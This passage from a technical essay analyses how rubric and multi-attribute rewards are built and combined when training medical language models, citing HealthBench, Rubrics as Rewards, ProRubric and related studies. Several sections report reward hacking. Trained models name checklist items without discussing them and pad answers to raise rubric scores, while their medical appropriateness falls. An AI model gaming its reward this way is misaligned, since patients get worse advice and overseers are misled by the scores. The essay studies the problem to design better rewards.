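1 / (1 + sum of the absolute correlations with the other rewards)

If completeness and thoroughness have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0 with everything else, each keeps half its weight, so together they count as one reward. The formula works well for duplicates, but it ignores the sign of the correlation. If safer answers tend to be less complete, with a correlation of −0.8, the safety and completeness rewards each lose 44% of their weight, even though they contain quite different information and their conflict is a good reason to keep both.

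Scores can also be correlated because of how people rate. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be believable. An officer who thought well of a man overall tended to rate him highly on everything. A doctor who is impressed by an answer's diagnosis may likewise give it a generous score for communication, so that the four scores on the form reflect little more than one overall opinion.

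A high correlation could come from a halo effect or a real connection, since careful answers may well be both accurate and clear. To find out which, researchers could change only the drug dose in an answer from correct to dangerous and ask different doctors to rate each version. The accuracy score should fall. If the clarity score falls too, the doctors' overall impression is probably affecting it. The same test would work on a language model that grades every attribute in one pass, like the judge used by Jin and colleagues.

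Asking raters to score one attribute at a time, or giving each attribute to different raters, should weaken the halo effect. Both take more of the experts' time.

### The price of finer feedback

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured that extra time in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, a study of AI-generated images. People took an average of 53 seconds to say which of two images they preferred overall. Judging a single attribute took from 13 seconds, for how funny the images were, to 56 seconds, for how distorted they were. Judging all eight attributes would take about 186 seconds, three and a half times as long as the overall judgement.

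The projects by Jin and Gu avoid this expense by replacing experts' ratings with scores from a language model or a program, but these attribute scores contain less direct expert judgement than a doctor's simple preference would.

Collins and colleagues also tested whether finer feedback is worth its cost. They used about 5,000 images that people had rated for how well they suited a written prompt. One reward model learned directly from the average ratings. Another first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as brightness and how well the objects matched the prompt, and then combined them in a weighted sum. The direct model predicted people's ratings better, even ignoring the cost of the extra labels. When people compared the images that each model favoured, they preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

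This result arose partly because the direct model could use anything in the image or prompt that predicted people's ratings, while the attribute model could use only 12 numbers. The attribute model therefore missed anything people cared about that those numbers did not capture. A medical reward model with four attributes would have the same problem if doctors valued something that was not on the form.

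AI models had supplied the attribute scores used in training, so the experiment was not a clean test of human feedback. Collins and colleagues therefore ran another in which they knew exactly which attributes mattered. A simple decision tree labelled each image good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time a model trained on those three attributes beat one trained only on the final label. Adding other attributes made little difference, and a model trained only on the wrong attributes did much worse.

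The later legal results fit this pattern. Cai and colleagues tested each part of their legal-element score separately. Choosing answers by their statutes alone gave an average of 59.95, close to the 60.27 from all four parts. Choosing by the legal parties alone gave 49.57, no better than the average candidate. For style and reasoning, the full score beat its best single part by 1.5 and 0.4 points, respectively. A developer with little expert time might therefore do better to find the one or two attributes that matter most than to ask for scores on all of them.

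## Written criteria as rewards

A doctor who gives an answer a low score for urgency usually has a particular failing in mind, but the score doesn't record it. A rubric can, because it lists what an answer to a specific question should and shouldn't contain. A judge checks the answer against each requirement, and the results become the reward.

### A rubric for the constructed case

A doctor might write these criteria for the man with indigestion and a tight jaw. The medical details are again illustrative, and the table assumes that the last line of answer B mentions a possible heart attack.

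| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance in the first two sentences | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that his symptoms could mean a heart attack | +6 | No | Yes |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | +4 | No | No |
| Recommends antacids before telling him to get help | −8 | No | Yes |

A common scoring rule is

score = points for every criterion marked "yes" / total positive points available

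Answer A scores 10/20 = 0.5 and answer B scores (6 − 8)/20 = −0.1, whereas B was ahead on the plain average of the attribute scores. The negative criterion lets the doctor penalise harmful content as well as omissions.

The doctor has built the context into the criteria. A rubric for a nurse asking about the same symptoms might require drug doses. A rubric can also reward something that preference labels discourage, such as asking about blood thinners in the earlier headache example.

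Dividing by 20 makes scores comparable across questions but does not change GRPO's advantages. Raising negative scores to 0, as some projects do, can change them. An answer that recommended antacids and never mentioned danger would score −0.4. If that were raised to 0, the answer would earn the same reward as B, so training would not favour B's late warning over no warning at all.

### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

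OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known set of medical rubrics. According to the OpenAI Forum, 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten for each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) lists the conversations' seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking context, responding under uncertainty, health data tasks, global health, depth of response, and communication suited to the user's expertise.

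Most criteria apply to only one conversation, and each carries between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 judges each criterion separately. The scoring rule above gives a score for each conversation, and the benchmark score is the average of these, clipped to between 0 and 1.

A smaller set, HealthBench Consensus, uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. OpenAI published results for several of its models in 2025:

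| | All of HealthBench | Hard conversations | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

Even GPT-4o met most of the consensus criteria, so the large differences between models came from the rest of the benchmark. GPT-4o scored exactly 0.0% on the hard conversations, but its underlying average may have been negative.

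OpenAI also compared the models' answers with answers written by physicians. GPT-4.1 and o3 matched or beat the physicians in all five areas assessed, but OpenAI cautioned, according to The Decoder, that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies. The format may therefore have favoured the models.

HealthBench Professional (2026) still uses physician-written rubrics, but it uses GPT-5.4 as the judge, adjusts scores for length and does not clip them. The length adjustment matters because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 63.4% for that model, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself. These scores can't be compared directly with the older HealthBench figures.

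### Training on the criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models, whereas HealthBench was built to measure them. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. The models could see a reference answer, which substituted for an expert's input.

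One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a man with severe acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three other criteria are important, including showing the calculation. One is optional, and one is a "pitfall" about the risk of correcting the acidosis too quickly.

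In training, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. Pitfalls were supposed to describe good behaviour, such as avoiding an error, so an answer gained credit for meeting them. The reward was

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. An answer that recommended the wrong dose but met every other criterion would earn 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. An answer with the right dose that omitted the calculation and the optional comment would earn the same score. The rubric's dose also comes from the reference answer, so a different dose would count as wrong even if a specialist could defend it.

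Gunjal and colleagues got the best results from a second version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, generating 16 answers to each question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a model trained on overall ratings without a rubric, the rubric-trained model did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than question-specific rubrics.

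In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Physicians had already written rubrics for these questions, so the researchers could compare the physicians' rubrics with ones written by a model.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
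| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into criteria added another 4.2. A rubric without a reference answer had almost no advantage over a rating that used one. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones, even though the test used physicians' criteria.

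The rubrics' coverage mattered more than their fine detail. In another set of runs, using only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at writing pitfall criteria, because anticipating serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise.

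Rewarding a model with rubrics worked better than the simpler method of training it to imitate good answers. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on expert answers scored only 20.4%. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a different model on 9,000 answers written to satisfy HealthBench rubrics. Its score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the questions it had trained on, with no sustained improvement on new ones. A rubric can reward many different answers that meet the same requirements, rather than only the one an example shows.

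### Drafts revised by physicians

To save physicians' time, Lyu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, had GPT-5.1 draft the rubrics. They collected 7,034 medical questions from public datasets, each with two AI answers. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and the model used the majority choice to draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician then marked errors, ambiguities and omissions, and a second checked the revised rubric. If the two disagreed, the rubric went through another round. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

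The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost $15,173. On average, each question cost about $2.16 and took 5.4 minutes of physicians' time, including at least one review and one independent check.

The team trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on the drafts and on the revised rubrics. The last two columns below come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | All of HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
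|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physicians' revisions | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Criteria from reusable principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |

GPT-5.1's drafts produced 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained on the hard questions. The physicians' revisions helped more on HealthBench as a whole and on reasoning, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower with the revisions than with the drafts. Lyu and colleagues write that the revisions made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the lower score. The comparison understates the physicians' contribution, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer they preferred when it wrote the drafts.

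Lyu and colleagues worked with physicians to write 119 reusable principles based on patterns in the revised rubrics. They organised the principles by urgency, type of uncertainty, the user's expertise and the task. For a possible emergency that needs more details, one principle requires calm language and ordered next steps, including when and where to seek care. GPT-5.1 classifies a new question, looks up the relevant principles and turns them into specific criteria. Adding 16,872 questions with this method raised the scores to 27.2 on HealthBench Hard and 87.2 on safety. Covering more questions therefore improved most results more than having physicians revise each rubric.

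Yang and colleagues went further and reused the criteria themselves, condensing similar HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the evidence provided. A model selects the ones that apply to each question, so it drops a requirement about the structure of a clinical note when the user wants a diagnosis. Models trained this way performed competitively with models trained on physicians' question-specific criteria. The selection step may explain why these general criteria worked better than the fixed list that Gunjal and colleagues applied to every question.

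### A hierarchy of criteria

Geng and colleagues sort each rubric's criteria into three groups. Proficiency covers the accuracy and completeness of the medical content, with weights that add up to 1. Excellence covers extras such as empathy. Safety covers serious violations, such as dangerous advice. Of two answers, the one with fewer safety violations ranks higher. Proficiency breaks ties, and excellence breaks any that remain.

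The rubrics that medical professionals had corrected became the model's examples for writing the next batch. By the end, 96.4% of the generated rubrics passed expert review.

In one published example, the question is whether endurance sport is a risk factor for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after a procedure to treat a related condition. A proficiency criterion with a weight of 0.08 requires the answer to identify high-level endurance sport as an established risk factor. An excellence criterion rewards balancing that warning with reassurance about returning to exercise. The safety criterion covers discriminatory language and disclosing private patient data. Geng and colleagues say their safety limits are specific to each question, but this one could apply to almost any question and does not mention a clinical danger.

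To test the reward model, licensed physicians judged answers to 795 questions without knowing which model had written each answer. The reward model chose the same overall winner as the physicians 86.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5. It detected 86.8% of the safety violations, so the strict priority on safety had no effect on the other 13%. Using the reward model to train Qwen3-8B improved overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety compliance by 21.7% on the team's own benchmark. The trained Qwen3-8B also beat versions trained with other medical reward methods on HealthBench.

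### Criteria from the patient's later record

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for raters' lack of feedback about patients by basing rubrics on hospital records. They split each patient's stay at a random point, usually near the middle. The model being trained is given only the record up to that point. A second model is given the whole record and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric based on what the care team did next. For example, the question might be whether to change a drug dose, and the rubric would reflect the change the team made.

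The researchers left out patients who died or were readmitted within two years, so that the later record would show successful care. The filter is sensible, but patients can also recover after an unnecessary test or despite a poor decision. The rubric can show what the clinicians did, but not whether another choice would have been better.

Training on the rubrics raised Qwen3-8B's score on held-back test records from 75.3% to 78.0%, about level with GPT-5's 77.8%. Merging the trained model's weights with the original model's raised it to 84.9%, so most of the improvement came at the merging stage, which used no further expert judgement. The same automated system wrote both the training and test rubrics, which may have favoured the trained model.

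As a more independent check, four physicians compared answers without knowing their source. The two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the final model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons, but the two family doctors preferred it in only 48.0%. The family doctors therefore saw no clear benefit from the higher rubric score.

The physicians also reviewed rubrics for 230 cases and considered 89% of the criteria relevant. When they graded answers against the rubrics, the automated judge agreed with 76.7% of their verdicts, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.42. Knowing what happened later can improve the criteria, but a judge still has to decide whether an answer meets them.

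### How lawyers and finance professionals wrote theirs

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 law and finance professionals to write questions based on their own work or their clients' enquiries. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They produced 500 legal tasks and 600 financial ones, with 19,356 criteria in total. PRBench tests existing models, so it does not show what training on these criteria would achieve.

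For each criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. A critically important criterion got 8 to 10 points, and a minor improvement got 1 to 3. Choosing the level first was meant to make the weights more consistent. Negative criteria could penalize irrelevant material, such as discussion of a US tax code section that did not apply to the case.

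Each criterion also had to test one thing, contain all the information needed to check it, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on the verdict. Criteria could not overlap, because a model would then lose points twice for the same mistake, but together they had to cover everything in a perfect answer. Writers were encouraged to indicate the relevant jurisdiction in the question, since the right legal answer often depends on it.

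A second expert reviewed and edited each task. Independent experts later agreed that 93.9% of the criteria they checked were valid. Agreement was lower on whether actual answers met the criteria. Across 101 tasks, two experts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.59. GPT-4.1, used as the judge, agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other, averaging 0.61, but even carefully worded criteria could be interpreted in different ways.

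### What a checkable criterion leaves out

The rules that make rubrics reliable also limit what rubrics can contain. Akyürek and colleagues require criteria on which most readers would agree. Gunjal and colleagues want judges to be able to check each criterion "without requiring external context or domain-specific knowledge". Lyu and colleagues ask for behaviour that is easy to verify from the text. These rules tend to exclude judgements that experts can't put into words or that take expertise to apply. Critics can therefore argue that a rubric loses tacit knowledge as a single score does, but at an earlier stage.

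For the man with the tight jaw, a doctor might want an answer that frightens him enough to call an ambulance but not so much that he panics. Judges could easily disagree about whether an answer does this. A rubric writer might replace this goal with the criterion "uses calm language", which is easier to check, but an answer could meet it and still leave the man thinking he can wait until morning.

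The family doctors in the study by Nagar and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. They did not reword or add any criteria when they reviewed the rubrics, yet the written comments show that they wanted answers to begin with the conclusion and to take limited resources into account when ordering tests. Reading the criteria had not prompted them to add these preferences. Their review also took only a few minutes, unlike the long interviews that uncovered neonatal nurses' unspoken cues.

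Defenders of rubrics can reply that the list of criteria need not be final. If experts see a bad answer with a high score, they can work out what is wrong and add a criterion. OpenAI describes a process in which physicians review answers and identify failures, and their feedback becomes rubrics. By June 2026 the physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers. Nagar and colleagues likewise used physicians' comments to propose new criteria. Those physicians had noticed that the model sometimes recommended a drug without mentioning the patient's current medications, so one proposed criterion was an explicit check for drug interactions.

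The family doctors could explain their preferences once they had real answers in front of them, which suggests that experts can put at least some of their unstated knowledge into words. Experts' overall choices can also help find flaws in a rubric. If a doctor consistently prefers the answer with the lower rubric score, a criterion may be missing or have the wrong weight.

But revising the criteria can capture only what an expert notices and can explain. A doctor who feels uneasy about an answer without knowing why can't turn that unease into a new criterion, and everyone who reads an answer may miss a dangerous omission. Some new criteria will also be narrower than the judgement behind them. A check for drug interactions catches an answer that ignores the patient's medicines, but it doesn't capture a pharmacist's sense of which interactions matter for a frail patient of 85. Geng and colleagues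 acknowledge that their method is harder to apply where medical guidelines are unclear, because it depends on expert consensus.

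## How criterion scores are combined

To turn a judge's verdicts on ten criteria into a reward, the developer must choose a rule for combining them. The rule determines how much success on one criterion can make up for failure on another, which researchers call compensation.

Most projects combine criterion scores with a weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. They call it implicit aggregation when the judge gives one overall score instead. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices. Weights set how much each score counts, and the aggregation rule determines how the scores are transformed and combined.

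### Weights and gates

In the constructed case, equal weights give answer A 0.675 and answer B 0.75, so the dangerous answer wins. Suppose instead that urgency has a weight of w and the other three attributes share the rest equally:

A = w + 0.567(1 − w)

B = 0.2w + 0.933(1 − w)

A overtakes B once w exceeds about 0.31. At 0.35, A scores 0.718 and B scores 0.677. But the policy could still beat A by improving B to a perfect 1.0 on accuracy, completeness and communication while leaving the warning in the last line. That version of B would score 0.720.

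A gate prevents this. For example, the developer could give a reward of 0 to any answer that scores below 0.5 for urgency, and average the four attributes for the rest. Answer A would keep its 0.675, and answer B would get 0 however good its diet advice became. Setting the threshold is itself a clinical decision, because an answer that scores 0.49 for urgency gets no reward, while one that scores 0.51 can earn full credit on the other attributes.

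### Balanced answers and average scores

Changing the weights also can't always make a balanced answer rank first. In the earlier example of giving a patient bad news, the balanced answer scored 0.45 on both accuracy and kindness. Whatever the weights, a weighted sum ranked either the accurate but unkind answer (1 and 0) or the kind but inaccurate one (0 and 1) above it.

A policy that chose between the two extreme answers at random would average 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for kindness, so it would score higher than the balanced answer on both measures. But half the patients would get accurate, unkind news and the other half would get kind, inaccurate news.

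The result depends on whether the developer combines the scores before or after averaging over patients. If the rule is to take the lower of the two scores, the random policy gets 0.5 when the developer applies the rule to the averages. When the developer applies it to each answer and then averages, the random policy gets 0 and the balanced policy gets 0.45. Combining the scores for each answer makes more sense for medical advice, because each patient has to act on the one answer they receive. GRPO already gives every answer its own reward, so a developer can use a rule like this without changing the algorithm.

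### When weights have little effect

The weight a developer gives an attribute may not match its influence on training. GRPO responds to differences between answers in a group, so an attribute matters little when all the answers score similarly on it. For example, urgency scores in a group might run from 0.45 to 0.55 and communication scores from 0 to 1. Even with triple weight, urgency can then change the total by at most 0.3, while communication can change it by 1. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the separate rewards can change which answers ordinary GRPO favours, and offers a version that avoids the problem.

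A model may also learn the easiest objective first, whatever its weight. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The models quickly learned to be brief, and their accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference.

Giving the brevity reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on problems from the AIME competition from 50.2% to 53.3% with ordinary GRPO, and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, which calculates a separate advantage for each reward. However, it also led to more long answers. With GDPO, the share over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

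Adding the rewards before comparing answers also discards information about how each total arose. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that answers with equal totals then receive equal advantages, even when their individual rewards differ. Computing a separate advantage for each reward preserves more of this information, but the advantages can still cancel out when added. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. With equal weights, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so each answer's total advantage is zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would tell these answers apart.

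### A summed reward that made medical answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most detailed evidence of compensation in medicine. The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions with long rubrics. A judge graded every criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of the grades. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the trained model on two measures.

The first measure, coverage, was the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria. The second, appropriateness, was the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer reflects the right decision for the user, including whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

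Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that message. One criterion was to avoid a referral so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

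The size of the fall depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as the average physician did, scoring 0.62 against 0.65. But with a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall was only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. Two judges also compared answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, one preferred the untrained model's medical answers 66% of the time and the other 94%.

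### Why easy criteria win under a sum

The incentive was visible before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the summed reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of the deletion and the unnecessary test were no larger than noise. The model could therefore raise its reward by dropping its most important advice and naming a checklist item.

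A small calculation shows why. Suppose an answer has three equally weighted criteria. The model meets the hard one with a probability of 0.3 and each of the two easy ones with a probability of 0.9. Under a sum, the expected reward is

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3

Raising the probability of meeting any one of the three criteria raises the expected combined score by 1/3 as much. If an easy criterion takes less learning to improve, the score provides no incentive to improve the hard one instead.

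Now suppose the answer earns the reward only if it meets all three. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Each unit of probability added to the hard criterion now adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the expected reward, while each unit added to either easy criterion adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Raising the hard criterion from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore adds 0.081, three times as much as raising an easy one from 0.9 to 1.0.

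### Grouping criteria that belong together

ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, applies this all-or-nothing rule within groups of criteria. Before training, a language model divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. The reward is

reward = total weight of the groups passed / total weight of all the groups

Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. Formally, a group's score is the product of its yes-or-no verdicts, so a single 0 makes the group's score 0. In practice, the language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge returns one verdict on the paragraph.

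Every paragraph also contains a failure clause, which describes something that makes an answer fail that group regardless of what else it says. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted the question's 32 criteria into four groups, covering emergency recognition, possible causes, the expected tests and clear communication. An answer fails the emergency recognition group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

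How the criteria are grouped matters as much as the rule. Neither A nor B satisfies all four criteria in the previous section's rubric for the man with the tight jaw. If the criteria formed one group, both answers would earn 0 and training could not favour A. Suppose instead that one group, with a weight of 18, requires the early ambulance advice and no antacids beforehand, and the other, with a weight of 10, requires the explanation and the warning not to drive. A would pass the first group and earn 18/28 = 0.64, while B would still earn 0.

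With ProRubric, Qwen3-4B reached 36.8 for appropriateness, against 26.0 with the summed reward. The researchers compared it with a series of other changes:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
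| Weighted sum, strong penalty for change | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Cutting answers by 42% barely helped, although length had seemed a likely cause. Tripling the weight of critical criteria while removing credit for formatting and duplicates did not help either. The strong KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the original model, kept appropriateness high mainly by preventing the policy from learning much.

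Changing only the aggregation helped. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving one overall score recovered nearly 40%. The overall score did as well as ProRubric without any rewriting of the criteria, and slightly better at the larger model size (47.6 to 45.8). These results support moving away from a sum of separate verdicts, but they don't show that all-or-nothing groups are the best replacement. Partial credit within groups worked about as well, and the benefit of the failure clauses was within the variation between training runs.

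Another experiment added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion had a large weight, equal to the average weight of a ProRubric group. With it, the ordinary weighted sum reached 34.2, almost the same score as grouping the original criteria, and ProRubric reached 43.1. Some of the damage therefore came from the absence of this requirement, and some from how the criteria were combined.

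### Why ProRubric stays below the untrained model

ProRubric stops an answer from making up for a failed criterion with others in the same group, but it still adds the groups together, so an answer can make up for failing one group by passing others. Adding material can help it pass more groups. ProRubric's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model, and the physicians' criteria penalise answers that bury the main point. The weakness also showed when the untrained model's answers were edited, as deleting the key recommendation lowered ProRubric's reward by only 2.2 points, perhaps because many of those answers were already failing the relevant group.

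But the untrained model met fewer of the question-specific criteria, and judges disagreed about which model was better overall. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's in about two-thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

Imitation did better than either form of reinforcement learning on appropriateness. The researchers trained the same model to copy answers from a public dataset, which kept only the answer with the highest rubric score from six candidates per question. The resulting model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, its score on the MedQA medical exam fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's hardly changed.

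### Results outside medicine

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other fields. This time, they judged appropriateness by four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and including only useful material. The table shows the change in score from the untrained model.

| Field | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
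| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| General dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The drop was largest in medicine, where merely naming a checklist item raised the score most. Science criteria often required a derivation, so naming an item didn't raise the score, but the policy could still raise it by adding material that nobody had asked for. Grouping the original science criteria recovered little of the loss, and ProRubric's rewritten descriptions recovered more. The researchers couldn't explain why the weighted sum improved writing.

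Users sometimes want breadth. On ResearchQA, a test of answers to scholarly questions, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1, because ProRubric tended to leave out niche cases. This suggests that a gate that works well for questions about emergencies could make literature reviews worse.

### Training on one dimension at a time

Lan and colleagues train on one dimension at a time instead of fixing weights between dimensions. The five dimensions they use for HealthBench's criteria are completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and each pass through the training data uses one.

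They compared this with an ordinary weighted average over the whole rubric, using 4,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing:

| Model | Weighted average | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are small but appear at every size. Alternating also roughly halved the time per training step, because the judge had fewer criteria to read.

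Lan and colleagues explain them with a theorem about variance, a measure of how widely rewards are spread. Suppose every dimension's reward has the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two is below ρ, which is less than 1. If the dimensions have weights β₁, β₂ and so on, which add up to 1, then

variance of the combined reward < σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)(β₁² + β₂² + …))

With five equal weights and ρ = 0.3, the combined reward has less than 0.44 times the variance of a single dimension. Measurements on real answers agreed with the theorem, with an average within-group variance of 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate dimensions. Lan and colleagues argue that the narrower spread makes good answers harder to distinguish from mediocre ones.

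The theorem is sound, but it is a weak explanation for results from GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that this division makes the advantages independent of the rewards' scale, so a narrower spread of rewards doesn't by itself weaken the signal.

Lower variance in the combined reward could matter if the judge's errors stayed the same size while the real differences shrank, because dividing by a small number magnifies both. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy. But averaging over more criteria also cancels out some of these errors. To support their explanation, Lan and colleagues would need to show that the combined reward has a lower ratio of real differences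 to errors, which the variance alone can't establish.

The order of the dimensions may matter more. Lan and colleagues tried a search that repeatedly trained briefly on each dimension, then did a full pass on whichever gave the best result. For Qwen3-4B, this raised the score from 0.712 with random orders to as much as 0.746. The search used every dimension three times, so the improvement came from the order rather than from extra training on any one dimension.

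All these scores measure how well answers meet the rubric. In the main experiments, Qwen3-32B both supplied the training reward and graded the final answers. When the smaller Qwen3-4B supplied the reward instead, it scored the finished policy at 0.84, while Qwen3-32B scored it at only 0.66. Lan and colleagues did not measure appropriateness separately, so despite the gains, their training could have caused the kind of damage that the weighted sum caused in the ByteDance-linked experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

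### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Some criteria, like the diet advice for the man with the tight jaw, deserve credit only under certain conditions. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these conditions as a graph, with arrows from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. A language model draws the graph for each rubric before training.

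Their method, GEAR, starts with the judge's score for each criterion, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the score by a factor for each prerequisite:

factor = q + (1 − q)λ

Here q is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the answer fails the prerequisite. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when a criterion applies only in certain situations. For example, a penalty for omitting a disclaimer might apply only if the answer gives clinical advice.

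Suppose the ambulance advice is a strong prerequisite for the diet advice, and the judge gives the diet advice 0.9. If the ambulance advice scores 0.1, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the diet advice's score falls to 0.25. If the ambulance advice scores 0.9, the factor is 0.92, and the diet advice's score falls only to 0.83. GEAR then takes a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

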